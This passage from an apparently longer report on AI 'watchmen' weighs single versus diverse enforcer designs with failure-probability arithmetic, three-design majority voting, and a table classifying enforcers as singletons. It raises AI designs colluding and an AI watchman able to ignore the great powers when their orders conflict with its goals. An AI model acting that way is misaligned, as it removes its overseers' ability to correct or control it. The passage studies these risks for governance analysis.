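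### Should all the watchmen be identical?

If every watchman had the same design, one bug could ruin every colony at once, because each watchman is stronger than the people it guards. Forethought suggests varying the designs, but notes that having more designs makes it more likely that one of them is flawed.

If each enforcer design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, using the same design in 50 places carries a 1% chance that all 50 fail. With 50 independent designs, the chance that all fail is practically zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Independent designs are therefore much riskier if a single failure ruins everyone, and safer if the damage stays local.

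Between these extremes, the result depends on *q*, the chance that a local failure spreads to all the others. Fifty designs have about a 50 × 1% × *q* chance of losing everything, while identical watchmen have a 1% chance, so diversity makes a total loss less likely if *q* is below 2%. Vacuum decay would always spread, so against it the watchmen should be as uniform and as well tested as possible. A missed lineage on Earth could easily spread too, unless defences elsewhere were strong.

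Even when damage stays local, diversity leaves the expected share of places lost at 1%. Its benefit is that when one place is lost, the other 49 usually survive to help or resettle it. This matters a great deal if losing all 50 places at once is far worse than losing one place on 50 separate occasions.

It may be better to put the diversity inside each place. If the same three independent designs guarded every place and any two could overrule the third, the system would fail only if at least two were flawed. The chance of that, and so of failure everywhere, would be about 0.03%, over 30 times lower than with one design. This resembles Neyman's checks and balances, and it protects against a watchman that does too much as well as one that does too little. But it requires that no design can overpower the other two, that they don't collude, and that their flaws are independent. Three watchmen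 that different companies trained on the same specification could all misread it the same way.

### Are these designs still singletons?

Keeping an enforcer narrow, divided or temporary more often changes how it might behave than whether it is a singleton. The table applies the two terms used since the start of the report.

| Design | Single enforcer? | Singleton in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
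| Goertzel's AI nanny | Yes, for up to 200 years | Yes |
| Neyman's single night watchman | Yes | Yes |
| Separate subsystems, or checks and balances | Yes as a whole, though no part need be | Yes |
| An American and a Chinese watchman | No, while they are equally strong | Only if they reliably act together |
| A watchman that relies on diplomacy | No | Probably not |
| A watchman on every probe | Yes within each star system | Arguably one, spread over many places |

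Dividing an enforcer internally doesn't enable outsiders to resist it. If three systems must agree before acting, a country is still powerless against them once they agree. The division protects the country only if at least one system refuses to join a wrongful action. The two national watchmen are different because each has its own force to use against the other. They are a form of shared enforcement, with the same danger of deadlock or war.

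The watchmen on the probes are harder to classify. No central agency could direct them quickly enough, but they would all enforce the same code and protect it against rivals, rather like Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, but backed by force. Once the galaxies lost contact, there would be many singletons, each supreme in its own region.

Neyman's amendment rule also affects who the singleton is. If the AI watchman always obeyed a consensus of the great powers, those powers together would be the highest decision-making agency. If it could ignore them, the AI itself would be the highest agency. Outsiders could not tell which was true until the powers gave the AI an order that conflicted with its goals.
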